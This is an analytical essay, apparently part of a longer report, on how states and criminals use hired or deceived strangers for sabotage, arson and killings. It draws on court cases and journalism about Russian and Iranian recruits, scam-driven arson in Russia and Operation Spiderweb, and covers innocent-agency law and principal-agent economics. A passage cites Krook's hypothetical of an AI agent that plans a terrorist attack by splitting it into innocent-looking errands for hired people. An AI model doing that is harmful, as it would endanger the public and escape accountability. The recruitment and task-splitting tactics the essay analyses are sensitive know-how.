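An intelligence service can give strangers better reasons to work for it than a customer of Besa Mafia could. It has money and will have more work to offer, and its officers live in a country that won't extradite them. Russia has used these advantages in Europe since 2022. Western European governments expelled many Russian intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia seems to have filled part of the gap with *low-level agents*, untrained people paid to commit sabotage or similar acts, whom the press often calls "disposable agents". Their trials have produced the fullest public record of what a well-funded actor can do with hired strangers.

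### Who Russia hired

ICCT and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, have counted 151 Russian-sponsored attacks, or about three a month. Poland had the most, with 31, followed by France with 20 and Germany and Lithuania with 15 each. One group poured green paint over Jewish sites in Paris, and another blew up a railway line in Poland, so the total is a poor measure of how much damage Russia did.

About 95 percent of the 172 perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Eleven were under 18, and 44 had a criminal record. Most of those who travelled to the target country for the job received only a few hundred euros. About 90 percent acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group.

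Recruiters seem to prefer groups. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), journalists posed as an Estonian land surveyor and wrote to Privet Bot, the Telegram account that had recruited Dylan Earl for the Leyton fire. The recruiter was sorry to hear that the surveyor worked alone and said a group could do more. ICCT also found several operations organised from inside prison, where Russian handlers used old contacts or made new ones.

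Schuurman found that the networks were hierarchical, with intelligence officers working through handlers and intermediaries so that they could deny their own role. According to the abstract of his study, *Russia's low-level agents*, the officers were not always careful, which makes it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance.

Of Schuurman's 145 agents, at least a third did repeat work and over a quarter worked in several countries. One group allegedly tried to burn commercial, transport and factory sites in the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, according to Eurojust's *Terrorist group responsible for arson attacks across Europe taken to court* (2026). An earlier version of Schuurman's study, *Russia's disposable agents* (2025), covered 127 people. The published title drops the word "disposable", which the findings on repeat work had made hard to defend.

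The share of repeat agents may be overstated, because police have more chances to catch someone who does more jobs. If each job carried a 20 percent risk of arrest, police would catch one in five of those who did a single job but about two in three of those who did five. Investigators also miss some of an agent's earlier jobs, which could make the share too low. Riehle argues that talk of disposable agents draws attention away from unidentified recruits who are moving on to harder tasks. Even if the true share were half as large, Russia would often be working with people it had already tried out.

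### How the jobs grow

Russian handlers typically started a recruit on a simple task for very little money, then raised both the difficulty and the pay. ICCT calls this "dual escalation", and in some cases it ended in arson or a bombing. A small first job tests whether a recruit turns up, follows instructions and reports back.

Recruiters offer much more money for riskier jobs. Russian-backed Telegram channels in Britain offered £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Privet Bot offered the invented surveyor $10,000 to destroy a piece of military equipment, payable only after the job. Agents who believed in the Russian cause often received several thousand euros, arguably because they would attempt larger attacks.

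A London case followed the same progression, although no state has been linked to it in court. The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) describe how Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian who was sometimes too poor to eat properly, did several small jobs for a man he knew only as "EL". In May 2025 EL offered him money to burn a car, on condition that he filmed it. Lavrynovych did not know that the car had once belonged to the prime minister, Keir Starmer.

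Lavrynovych set the fire and handed his phone to a helper, who had not known what the job was. The helper filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran. EL sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more, but the car had gone, and EL did not pay him. Lavrynovych still agreed to burn two houses, and within five days of the first fire he had set light to both front doors. Starmer's relatives were asleep upstairs in one of the houses, but everyone escaped unhurt.

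The judge sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years in prison and his friend Stanislav Carpiuc to two. Carpiuc had helped to find the other man and tried to collect the money, and nobody had promised him more than £100. The judge concluded that EL had used Lavrynovych to advance a cause he knew nothing about, but did not say whose cause it was. On the evidence in court, this was level 1, fully remote. Lavrynovych never saw the person behind the EL account, but he set all three fires requested, even though he was not paid for the first.

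### The warehouse fire in Leyton

Earl had his target, the Leyton warehouse, within days of contacting Privet Bot, according to CNN reporting carried by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. Jake Reeves passed the job to Nii Mensah, who carried it out with Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena.

Earl was due to receive £9,000. He got less because he went ahead early, without his handler's approval, according to BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. The fees disclosed in court, including the £20,000 that Reeves reportedly offered Mensah, were about 2 percent of the £1.3 million in damage.

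The fire could easily have killed someone. A lorry driver was in his vehicle beside the warehouse and tried to put the flames out. A building with flats on its upper floors stood five metres away, and the emergency services evacuated the residents. The businesses had to relocate, and the Central Criminal Court noted that their staff were afraid. Ten days after the Leyton fire, someone set fire to a warehouse in Spain that belonged to Meest, one of the two businesses.

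The crew left a great deal of evidence. The CPS prosecuted the case using footage from security and traffic cameras, phone records, and DNA from a knife that Rose had dropped at the scene. The driver had used a car registered in his own name. Remote principals need proof that a job is done, and Mensah had filmed the fire so that Earl could watch it. Police recovered the video, which helped to convict the people who had supplied it.

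Earl and Reeves became the first people convicted under Britain's National Security Act 2023 for activity linked to a foreign state. In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison, Reeves to 12, Mensah to nine, Rose to eight and Asmena to seven. Ashton Evans received nine years for drug dealing and for not reporting the plans, which he knew about. The judge held that the fire's connection to terrorism made the crime more serious, even for the men who had not known about that connection.

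By then Earl was looking for professionals, because the friends of friends who had set fire to a warehouse with a can of petrol were not enough for the planned attack in Mayfair. The client wanted the building reduced to ashes, and Earl told Evans he would pay no more than a quarter of the fee for anything less. He also asked whether Evans could put him in touch with the IRA or the Kinahan crime family, an international drug gang.

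### The parcels that caught fire

On 19 July 2024 a courier in Vilnius posted four parcels containing incendiary devices, two to Britain through DHL and two to Poland through DPD. One caught fire at Leipzig airport the next morning, shortly before it was due to be loaded onto a cargo plane. The second burned in a truck near Warsaw and the third in a warehouse in Birmingham. The fourth failed, and Polish officers intercepted it. In a statement published by Lithuania's State Security Department, prosecutors say that people linked to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, organised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

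In *Revealed*, Weiss and Kopaleishvili (2025), working with reporters from several countries, trace the chain of command to a GRU unit for special tasks. They report that the unit used a Telegram account called VWarrior to direct Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian wanted in his own country for smuggling arms. Mikhailov instructed the couriers on Telegram under the name "Jarik Deppa". The reporters believe he is now in Azerbaijan.

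The goods reached Vilnius through old friendships. A retired Soviet submarine commander said he needed someone in Latvia to pass on a parcel for his relatives. One of his former comrades, Andrei Baburov, asked Vasily Kovacs, whose son is Baburov's godson. Kovacs wondered why anyone needed couriers for something they could post, but felt he couldn't refuse. When a motorcycle accident left Kovacs unable to help, Baburov turned to another former submariner, in Riga, and sent him photographs of their navy days. Baburov says he thought he was helping to move massage pillows, and a relative of Kovacs says Kovacs thought so too.

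The first attempt failed on 28 June because the courier, Aleksandras Šuranovas, got lost in a new apartment complex and never found the rented flat where he was supposed to collect the parcels, according to LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU's parcel bomb plot* (2025). Mikhailov had to send another man back to make the devices safe. The goods then travelled to Kaunas, on to Moldova by an unknown route, and back to Riga on a tourist bus. Šuranovas allegedly posted them three weeks after getting lost. By then the operation had used about a dozen people to send four parcels.

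The fires did less damage than the Leyton fire. The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* puts it in the hundreds of thousands of euros. But a fire on board a plane could have killed its crew. Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, called it "just a happy coincidence" that the parcel burned on the ground. In LRT's *Топ-менеджер DHL в деле о самовозгорающихся посылках* (2026), a senior DHL manager says the company was lucky the plane was late. Damage is therefore a poor measure of this operation's reach, because the outcome depended on a flight schedule that nobody in the chain controlled.

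This case was closer to level 2 than to level 1. Mikhailov worked from abroad, and one defendant told the court he had followed instructions from a man in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, according to Vakarų ekspresas' *Kaltinamasis padegamųjų DHL siuntų byloje* (2026). But some of the couriers helped because they trusted a friend, and others had worked for Mikhailov before. Šuranovas had allegedly supplied devices to a 17-year-old Ukrainian who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius that May.

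Mikhailov also allegedly directed the fire that destroyed Warsaw's Marywilska 44 shopping centre and more than 1,300 shops the same month. Weiss and Kopaleishvili name the 17-year-old as the arsonist there too. Polish prosecutors give him a smaller role, saying that a handler in Russia ordered him to go there and film the fire and the emergency services, according to Notes from Poland's *Four go on trial in Warsaw over arson attacks carried out on Russian orders* (2026). The Insider's *Lithuania convicts 18-year old Ukrainian for IKEA arson ordered by Russian intelligence* reports that a Lithuanian court sentenced him to three years and four months over the IKEA fire. Four other men went on trial in Warsaw in October 2026.

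A five-country team investigating the parcels identified 22 suspects, according to Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026). The team also found that test parcels had gone to the United States and Canada, and it discovered two more in Amsterdam. Searches turned up explosives equivalent to more than six kilograms of TNT, which investigators suspect were for other attacks.

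Five people are on trial in Vilnius, and all have pleaded not guilty. Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026) reports that officers regard them as operatives and intermediaries, and that the organisers in Russia remain out of reach. Diena.lt's *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* reports that the court was still reviewing video and audio recordings in October 2026.

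Courts have ruled on related plots. In July 2026 a Polish court sentenced a Russian, Igor R., to seven years for spying and helping to send a parcel bomb that turned up in a courier's warehouse in the Łódź region, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Śląskie* (2026). In August a court in Stuttgart convicted a Ukrainian who had arranged for GPS trackers to be posted from Germany to Ukraine at the request of an acquaintance in Russian-occupied Mariupol. It sentenced him to 15 months, which he had already served. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports that the court acquitted two other men because prosecutors could not prove they knew about the plot.

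### Why Russia turned to professionals

In May 2026 Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reported that in 2023 Russian services had relied mainly on one-time agents found on the internet. In 2024 and 2025, it said, they put more effort into building "complex sabotage cells" from organised crime groups. They preferred former soldiers, police officers and Wagner fighters, and trained more people inside Russia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*.

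Trained people cost more and are harder to replace, so Russia presumably wanted something that online recruits were not providing. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that Russia was hiring criminals because it could not use its own people. He called the criminals unreliable and not very professional, and said the authorities usually caught them. Russia may also have become more ambitious. The ABW says Russia now accepts that people may die in its attacks.

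But the change was probably less sharp than the ABW's dates suggest. The Leyton, Marywilska and parcel attacks all happened in 2024, when the move to professionals was supposedly under way, and the Leyton crew were plainly amateurs. The ABW also opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous 33 years, and an agency that investigates more will uncover more complicated networks.

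In the November 2025 attack on the Polish railway, professional methods helped the saboteurs escape more than they helped them do damage. Three Ukrainians entered Poland, blew up a section of track used for deliveries to Ukraine, and went straight back to Belarus. One reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine. The three got away, unlike the Leyton crew, but did not derail a train or injure anyone.

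An intelligence service that trains its agents in its own country is no longer acting fully remotely, because it meets them, judges them in person and can threaten their families. Russia has the territory to do this, but an actor that can only send messages and money could not use the same approach.

### Iran's recruits in Israel and Europe

Iran has recruited Israelis online in much the same way. Israel's internal security service, Shin Bet, said that it uncovered 13 serious Iranian plots in 2024 and that prosecutors charged 27 Israelis. One young couple near Tel Aviv allegedly started with graffiti and then burned cars. The man then allegedly agreed to commit a murder, but police arrested him before he carried it out.

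The recruits did better at collecting information than at violence. Seven Israelis from the Haifa area allegedly carried out about 600 tasks over two years, many of which involved photographing military sites. These sites included the Nevatim air base, which Iranian missiles hit in 2024. The photographs may have helped Iran aim the missiles, although it could have located a large air base without them. By the end of 2025, Israel had not reported any assassinations by online recruits.

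The best-known of these cases involved meetings in person, so it was not fully remote. Moti Maman, a businessman in his seventies from Ashkelon, let Iranian agents smuggle him into Iran twice in 2024 to discuss killing Israeli leaders, including the prime minister. He asked for $1 million in advance and received €5,000. An Israeli court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

In Europe, Iran has relied more on criminal gangs. In March 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Sweden's Foxtrot network and its leader, Rawa Majid, and said the network had organised an attack on the Israeli embassy in Stockholm for Iran. ICCT hypothesises that Russia passed some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran because Iran could use Foxtrot. This would explain why ICCT found so few incidents in Scandinavia.

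The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said in October 2025 that it had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a year. Few such plots seem to have reached their target. In one that did, attackers stabbed Pouria Zeraati, a presenter for the opposition channel Iran International, outside his London home in March 2024, but he survived.

### Recruits inside Ukraine and Russia

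Russia has recruited far more people inside Ukraine than ICCT has found in the rest of Europe. By late 2025, Ukrainian authorities had counted more than 800 recruits over two years. About 240 of them, or roughly 30 percent, were minors, some as young as 11, compared with 6 percent in ICCT's data. Many recruits were asked to burn army vehicles or railway equipment, and some to carry bombs.

Handlers may have killed some of these recruits deliberately. In February 2025 a man died when the bomb he was carrying exploded at an army recruitment office in Rivne, injuring several soldiers. In March a bomb exploded in Ivano-Frankivsk while two teenagers were carrying it, killing one and badly injuring the other. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russian handlers had detonated both devices remotely. The SBU has a reason to stress this, since it wants to frighten teenagers away from such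 offers, and outsiders can't easily rule out an accident. If the SBU is right, the handlers gave up the chance to use these recruits again in exchange for a more certain explosion and fewer witnesses.

Ukraine has used hired people in Russia, apparently with more success. In December 2024 a bomb killed Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's chemical and nuclear defence troops, outside an apartment building in Moscow. A source in the SBU, Ukraine's security service, claimed responsibility. Russian authorities arrested a 29-year-old Uzbek, who said that Ukrainian intelligence had promised him $100,000 and a new life in Europe. A confession in Russian custody is weak evidence. If it is roughly true, though, a state can kill a well-known general through a recruit with no military background, as long as it supplies the parts that need expertise, such as the bomb.

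### Does fear count as success?

Much of the Russian campaign looks weak when judged by fire damage, but Marta Tuul, a spokeswoman for Estonia's security service KAPO, thinks this is the wrong measure. She told OCCRP that an attack has worked if people panic and doubt that the state can function. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence think tank, called the mass recruitment "trash fishing" because few recruits are useful but recruiting them costs almost nothing.

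Investigations add to the burden on the defenders. The investigation of the five defendants in Vilnius involved more than 30 searches and help from nine countries, and the case file runs to 49 volumes. *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026), a commentary by the British defence institute RUSI published by Euractiv, argues that small incidents add up to a campaign to make supporting Ukraine more expensive. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’* adds that police who treat each fire as ordinary arson can miss the campaign.

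There is clearly some truth in this, but the same failure to connect incidents also limits the fear. When a home improvement store burned in Łódź in July 2024, local media blamed badly stored chemicals. Polish prosecutors later confirmed that it was sabotage, but until then the fire can't have made anyone afraid of Russia. Privet Bot also didn't need real attacks to create an impression. One of its advertisements presented fires in Romania as the work of saboteurs, but the footage came from unrelated accidents.

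The political results are also hard to see. Poland, France, Germany and Britain suffered more than half of the incidents in ICCT's count, yet after four years ICCT still listed them among Ukraine's strongest supporters. Their support might have been greater without the attacks, but none of this research measures that.

Spreading fear also does little for a principal who needs a particular thing destroyed. In September 2024 a GRU network sent two teams, one after the other, to burn the equipment of a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine's army. The second team, which had travelled from Spain, could not set the equipment on fire.

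## What can people be made to do without knowing the purpose?

Most of the people Russia hired in Europe knew they were breaking the law, even if they did not know who was paying them. Someone who thinks a job is innocent sees no legal risk in it, and so is less likely to refuse it or ask for more money. The Americans who reposted stolen goods and the truckers who drove off with stolen tequila thought their jobs were innocent. Other principals have used deception to stage rallies, start fires, attack airfields and kill a man. The airfield attack and the killing are the most impressive examples, but both depended on people who were there in person.

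### Two ways to hide a purpose

A principal can hide the purpose of a task that is legal in itself, such as driving a truck or collecting a parcel. A principal can also split a project so that nobody sees enough of it to become suspicious. Krook imagines an AI agent that plans a terrorist attack and hires different people to buy supplies, rent storage space and get tickets to a sports event. Each errand is legal, and someone who knew about only one would have no reason to refuse it.

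Splitting a project among several people reduces the number who know its purpose, but seldom to zero. Krook's example leaves out the last step, in which somebody has to put the parts together and carry out the attack. That person would almost certainly realize what it is. In the Russian parcel plot of 2024, one of the men who moved the goods says he thought they were massage pillows, but whoever built the devices must have known what they were.

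### Whom the law blames

Courts in England and in countries that inherited its common law apply a doctrine called *innocent agency*. A person who deceives another into doing something criminal is guilty as if they had done it themselves. The deceived person is not guilty, because they lacked the intention or knowledge that the offence requires.

The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for lawyers, describes an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had tried to deceive the nurse, not the child.

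Prosecutors must show that the deceiver caused the other person's act, not merely helped with it. They can also combine the two people's acts. If a fraudster sends a shop a false order and an unwitting helper collects the goods, the fraudster is guilty of the whole offence, even though neither person did everything it requires.

The doctrine protects only people who really don't know they are committing a crime. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse knew they were committing arson, so it would not have covered them. Krook adds that people who suspect a crime and deliberately avoid asking may be guilty too. Krook also points out that if an AI acted on its own, a court has nobody to convict as the deceiver. Even a human deceiver may be in a country that will not hand them over, which leaves the police with only the proxy to question.

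### Rallies organised from St Petersburg

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, Russia, organised political rallies in the United States. Its employees ran social media accounts in the names of invented Americans. According to a US Department of Justice indictment from February 2018, they used these accounts to advertise the rallies, write to the press and recruit helpers. Posing as activists who lived in the United States, they said they could not attend in person.

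The first rally in the indictment took place in New York on 25 June 2016. To promote rallies across Florida on 20 August, the company bought Facebook advertisements that reached more than 59,000 people there, of whom over 8,300 clicked. It paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to play Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. In September it paid the Clinton impersonator to travel to New York and play her again. By then it had a list of more than 100 Americans it had contacted, with their political views and what it had asked each to do.

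The Americans knew what they were doing but not for whom. On 12 November, after the election, the company organised one rally in New York to support Donald Trump and another to oppose him. According to the indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the Americans did not know they were communicating with Russians. One of the company's employees later wrote to a relative that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people".

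The rallies were level 1, with the small reservation that three employees had earlier visited the United States. Two spent three weeks touring at least nine states in June 2014 to gather intelligence, and a third visited Atlanta that November. But these trips were about two years before the rallies, and the company got some of its most useful local knowledge online. An activist in Texas advised one of the invented Americans to concentrate on "purple states", where either party might win, and the company adopted both the phrase and the advice.

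This is good evidence that a remote principal can get strangers to do lawful things they already partly want to do. It is weaker evidence of influence, because the indictment gives no attendance figures and many Americans were protesting against Trump in November 2016 without Russian help.

### Fires to catch imaginary criminals

Phone fraudsters have persuaded Russians to commit plainly illegal acts, including setting fire to army recruitment offices, banks and police cars. The independent Russian news outlet Mediazona counted 187 such attacks from the start of the full-scale war in 2022 to the end of 2024. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025) also lists at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election, mostly with dye, fire or fireworks.

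The callers usually begin by posing as officials and stealing the victim's savings. They then tell some victims that setting a fire will help the security services catch the thieves, or that it will get the money back. These victims may be the cheapest proxies on record, since the callers take their money instead of paying them. But they require a lot of attention, often from several callers at once. Callers spoke to an 82-year-old in Perm at least 155 times in nine days.

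Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old in St Petersburg, believed that a fire at a recruitment office would lure out the people who had robbed her. In August 2023 she got nervous at the door and dropped her bottle of flammable liquid. She lit the spill and went home, expecting someone to thank her. When two plainclothes officers knocked at two in the morning, she calmly let them in. A military court sentenced her to ten years in prison.

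Few people go this far. Most victims break off contact once their money has gone, according to Mediazona. Phone scammers approached half of Russians in 2025, according to data from the security firm Kaspersky Lab cited by the Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan in an article for CEPA, an American think tank. If the scammers were as busy in 2024, when Mediazona counted 139 attacks including those on polling stations, there was about one attack for every half a million people approached. Nobody knows how many of those people were asked to start a fire, so the share who complied when asked could be far higher. Still, the callers had to try an enormous number of people to find those who would obey, and most of the fraud covered its own costs whether or not it led to an attack.

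Soldatov and Borogan think the callers succeed because many Russians are too afraid of the FSB, the domestic security service, to question someone who claims to work for it. If they are right, the method would be less effective elsewhere. It isn't clear who wants the fires set. Russian prosecutors say that organisations linked to Kyiv finance the callers, while the Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls.

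Russian judges treated the arson as deliberate in all 45 published verdicts that Mediazona examined, although in 26 of them they accepted that someone had deceived the defendant. A common-law court might well have convicted too, since the defendants meant to start a fire. Outcomes are known for 56 people or cases, including 30 suspended sentences and 13 prison sentences.

The fires were level 1, but callers who want a bomb delivered also need someone to supply it. In December 2025, police in Volgodonsk, in southern Russia, stopped a 16-year-old girl with a large rucksack outside the city hall. She thought she was carrying money for a corrupt official and helping the FSB catch him. The rucksack held a bomb equivalent to about 10 kilograms of TNT. She had collected it from a place the callers showed her in a photograph, so someone had presumably left it there.

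The Moscow Times' *FSB Accuses Ukraine of Using Elderly Russian Women as Suicide Bombers* (2026) reports a similar allegation about five women who had lost their savings or homes to fraud. The FSB says Ukrainian intelligence sent them to deliver bombs disguised as household items, which would have killed the women along with the targets. The FSB has an obvious interest in making this claim, as Ukraine's security service does when it accuses Russian handlers of blowing up their own recruits.

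### A false reason for a real crime

Handlers can also admit that a job is illegal but lie about how serious it is. Many Russian teenagers who set fire to railway equipment thought they were taking part in insurance fraud. Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) counts at least 240 people under 18 whom Russian police have detained over sabotage or terrorist attacks since 2022. The authorities gave money as the motive in 205 of these cases. Fees start at about $130 and often go unpaid.

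Pavel Khazov and Kosmos Nevolainen, aged 15 and 16, found such a job online and burned the cab of a locomotive in August 2024. An explosion threw Khazov onto the tracks, where the locomotive's door landed on him. He apparently did not know exactly which side of the war he was helping. He was sentenced to nine years and Nevolainen to six.

Lying about the purpose may do more to keep pay low than to find people. In March 2026 the FSB in the Sverdlovsk region said it had advertised for saboteurs as a "social experiment" and found ten willing people in three hours. A cover story about insurance is also hard to believe when the target is a fighter jet. In January 2024 a 17-year-old set fire to an Su-34 at an air base in the Chelyabinsk region, and Ukrainian military intelligence published the video. One client offered a different group $800,000 to burn a jet, compared with $260 for railway equipment.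 Teenagers who attack military targets usually say they never received the large sums.

Russian handlers in Europe lied about the victims when they posted a bounty in a white supremacist chat group. Anyone who accepted would have known they were attacking a home, but not that they were doing it for Russia. ICCT does not say where or when this happened, or whether anyone took the job, so the case shows only that handlers have tried this deception.

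### The driver who came for a parcel

On 25 March 2024, scammers phoned William Brock, an 81-year-old in South Charleston, Ohio, demanded $12,000 to get his nephew out of jail, and threatened to kill Brock if he didn't pay. They, or an accomplice, then used the Uber app to send a driver, Lo-Letha Hall, to collect a package from his house. Brock shot and killed Hall. CBS News' *Uber driver shot and killed by 81-year-old Ohio man* reports the sheriff's account that Hall was unarmed, threatened nobody and asked only about the package.

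Brock held her at gunpoint, took her phone and demanded to know who had called him. She could not tell him. When she tried to get back into her car, he shot her, and after a struggle he shot her twice more. She died in hospital.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Brock of felony murder, felonious assault and kidnapping. Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him the following month to 21 years to life in prison, and that no evidence suggested Hall knew about the scam. After the verdict, the county prosecutor said nobody had caught the scammers, according to NTD's *83-Year-Old Convicted of Killing Ohio Uber Driver*.

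This was level 1, and it took very little effort because the scammers didn't need a recruiter. Uber already had drivers nearby who would go to a stranger's house for an ordinary fare. But Hall had no way of knowing that the man who opened the door had spent the morning listening to death threats. A courier who knew the purpose of the trip might have stayed in the car or refused to go.

### Drones in the roofs of cabins

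On 1 June 2025, drones flew out of trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the operation, known as Spiderweb, had damaged 41 aircraft, half of them beyond repair. Meduza's *Kyiv’s patsies* (2025) reports that Ukraine's allies estimate that 10 to 13 were destroyed, while Moscow says it lost none. Russian investigators later valued the damage at 2 billion roubles, or about $26 million, according to Komersant's *The investigation has been completed*.

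The truckers were Russians who thought they were delivering prefabricated cabins. Mediazona (2025) reports that two of them had heard about the job from someone at a truck stop. Some said a caller had told them where to park. The Barents Observer reports that one stopped at a petrol station about six kilometres from the Olenya air base in the far north.

By Ukraine's account, this operation also relied on agents in Russia and long preparation, so it doesn't prove what a principal can do with only a phone and unsuspecting drivers. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says it set up a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, where its agents rented an office and warehouses and bought five trucks. The drivers carried ordinary goods first, which made the business look genuine. Zelensky said the operation took more than a year and a half to prepare.

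The man who ran the company, Artem Timofeev, was a fully trusted local, which makes the attack level 2. RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's operation* reports that the SBU secretly took him and his wife to Lviv, in western Ukraine, for a polygraph test before the operation. The drivers' ignorance was still valuable because nobody who knew about the drones had to travel with them. Timofeev and his wife left for Kazakhstan a few days before the attack.

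The Insider's *Russian truck drivers who unknowingly transported Ukrainian drones during Operation Spiderweb* reports that four of the five drivers face terrorism charges and possible life sentences. The fifth died when his cargo exploded too early, and his drones never reached the fifth air base.

### The prank in Kuala Lumpur

In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, and he died soon after. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they had thought it was a prank for a video show.

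If the women were telling the truth, this is the most extreme thing that anyone in these cases did unwittingly. But it was not fully remote. Men whom investigators identified as North Koreans had met the women in person, paid them to play harmless tricks on strangers, and rehearsed with them in public places. The rehearsals made the story believable and taught the women what to do. Somebody also had to bring the poison to the airport, and four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia the same day.

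No court decided whether the women had known the purpose. Malaysian police at first said they had, and in 2018 a judge found enough evidence for the trial to continue. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019. The next month they accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser charge of causing hurt, and both women soon went home.

### What ignorance costs the principal

People who don't know the goal cannot pursue it when something goes wrong. The girl in Volgodonsk opened her rucksack for a policeman because she believed they were on the same side. A bomber who knew the plan would probably have lied or run. Ukraine's planners avoided this problem by asking the truckers only to drive and park, and using the drones for the attack. A principal who cannot make a job that simple needs either a proxy who knows more or somebody nearby to step in.

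Unwitting proxies also can't protect themselves. Hall and the fifth trucker died. A 19-year-old woman in Krasnoyarsk suffered second-degree burns when she set fire to a cash machine in December 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 34 attempted arson attacks recorded in Russia in December* (2024). A distant principal may not care about the proxy, but a proxy's death can also make the job fail. A courier who is killed can't bring back the parcel, and because of the explosion that killed the trucker, Ukraine failed to hit one of its five targets.

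Such proxies also have little reason to keep quiet. In 39 of the 45 Russian arson verdicts, the defendant confessed fully. How much a confession hurts the principal depends on whom the proxy has met. The deceived arsonists could give the police only phone numbers and false names, and Mediazona found that the authorities had been unable to catch the callers. But the truckers had worked for a real company with a real manager, and Russian police put out a wanted notice for Timofeev the day after the attack, when he was already abroad.

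## Why do hired strangers so often fail?

Even proxies who know the goal of a job can be unreliable. Someone who hires another person usually can't see how well that person is working, and the two seldom want exactly the same thing. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. A homeowner who doubts a builder can visit the site, ask previous customers or sue. Wagner had none of these options with the men who burned the Leyton warehouse, and the men had no recourse against Wagner when the money did not arrive.

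### Control leaves evidence

Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* uses terrorists' internal documents to study how secret groups manage their members. Leaders have to delegate, but they want to know where the money went and whether members attacked the right target. They keep control through reports, accounts and further instructions, all of which police can intercept or seize. A group that communicates less is safer, but its leaders can't correct a member who is wasting money or planning something foolish.

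In Leyton, Wagner gave the crew little instruction, disliked the result, and then demanded to approve the next fire in advance. That would have required more messages, which could be used as evidence, as was the video that let Earl check the crew's work and later helped convict them.

Leaders of an ordinary terrorist group can also punish members who disobey, but those members know names and can threaten to give them to the police. Distance weakens both threats, because a proxy who has only dealt with a Telegram account has little to tell the police, and a principal with nobody nearby has few ways to punish a proxy who disappears.

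Shared beliefs help less than one might expect. In a chapter on terrorist financing, Shapiro argues that important members of terrorist groups often want different things, and he criticises the common picture of terrorists as equally committed purists. Even completely loyal members would still need to communicate, because a leader abroad may know which target matters politically while the person on the spot knows which one has a guard.

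### Who answers the advertisement

A principal who can't judge applicants also tends to attract the wrong ones, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) applied the idea to chat channels where thieves sold stolen card details for pennies on the dollar. They called these channels "lemon markets", after the slang for a bad used car. A buyer who can't tell a working card from a dead one will pay only what an average card is worth. People with good cards make more by using them or selling to partners they trust, so they leave, and the average gets worse. "Rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing, add to the cost of every honest sale. Herley and Florêncio concluded that organised gangs avoid this cost, while the open channels are left with newcomers and the people who cheat them.

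Hiring strangers for a crime works in much the same way. Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to a principal, and half the people who reply could do it. A principal who pays in advance and can't tell who is capable would lose money on average by offering more than $5,000. If capable people want at least $6,000, only dishonest or incompetent people will accept. The murder sites were an extreme case, because the seller was nearly always a fraud.

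Paying only after the job is done deters recruits who would take the money and disappear, and Privet Bot offered $10,000 on those terms. But the recruit then has to trust an anonymous account, and people with a safer way to earn the money have little reason to take that risk. Those who remain are often poor or very young, like Roman Lavrynovych, who lit three fires in London, or the 13-year-olds whom Swedish gangs approach. They may be willing to do the work, but they are seldom good at it.

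### How far can extra recruits make up for bad ones?

A principal who can't find reliable people might simply hire more of them. A small model shows what this gains and what it costs.

Suppose a project has *n* steps, and the principal hires *k* people for each. Each person succeeds with probability *p*, and a step works if at least one of them does. All *k* people fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the step works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The project succeeds only if every step works, which has probability [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]^*n*.

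Each recruit may also expose the project, by talking, getting caught or being a police officer. If each does so with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *nk* recruits exposes it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nk*).

The table uses five steps, *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.05. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any case. The last column assumes that whether a recruit succeeds is independent of whether they expose the project.

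| People per step | Total hired | All steps succeed | Someone exposes the project | Success without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2% | 23% | 0.2% |
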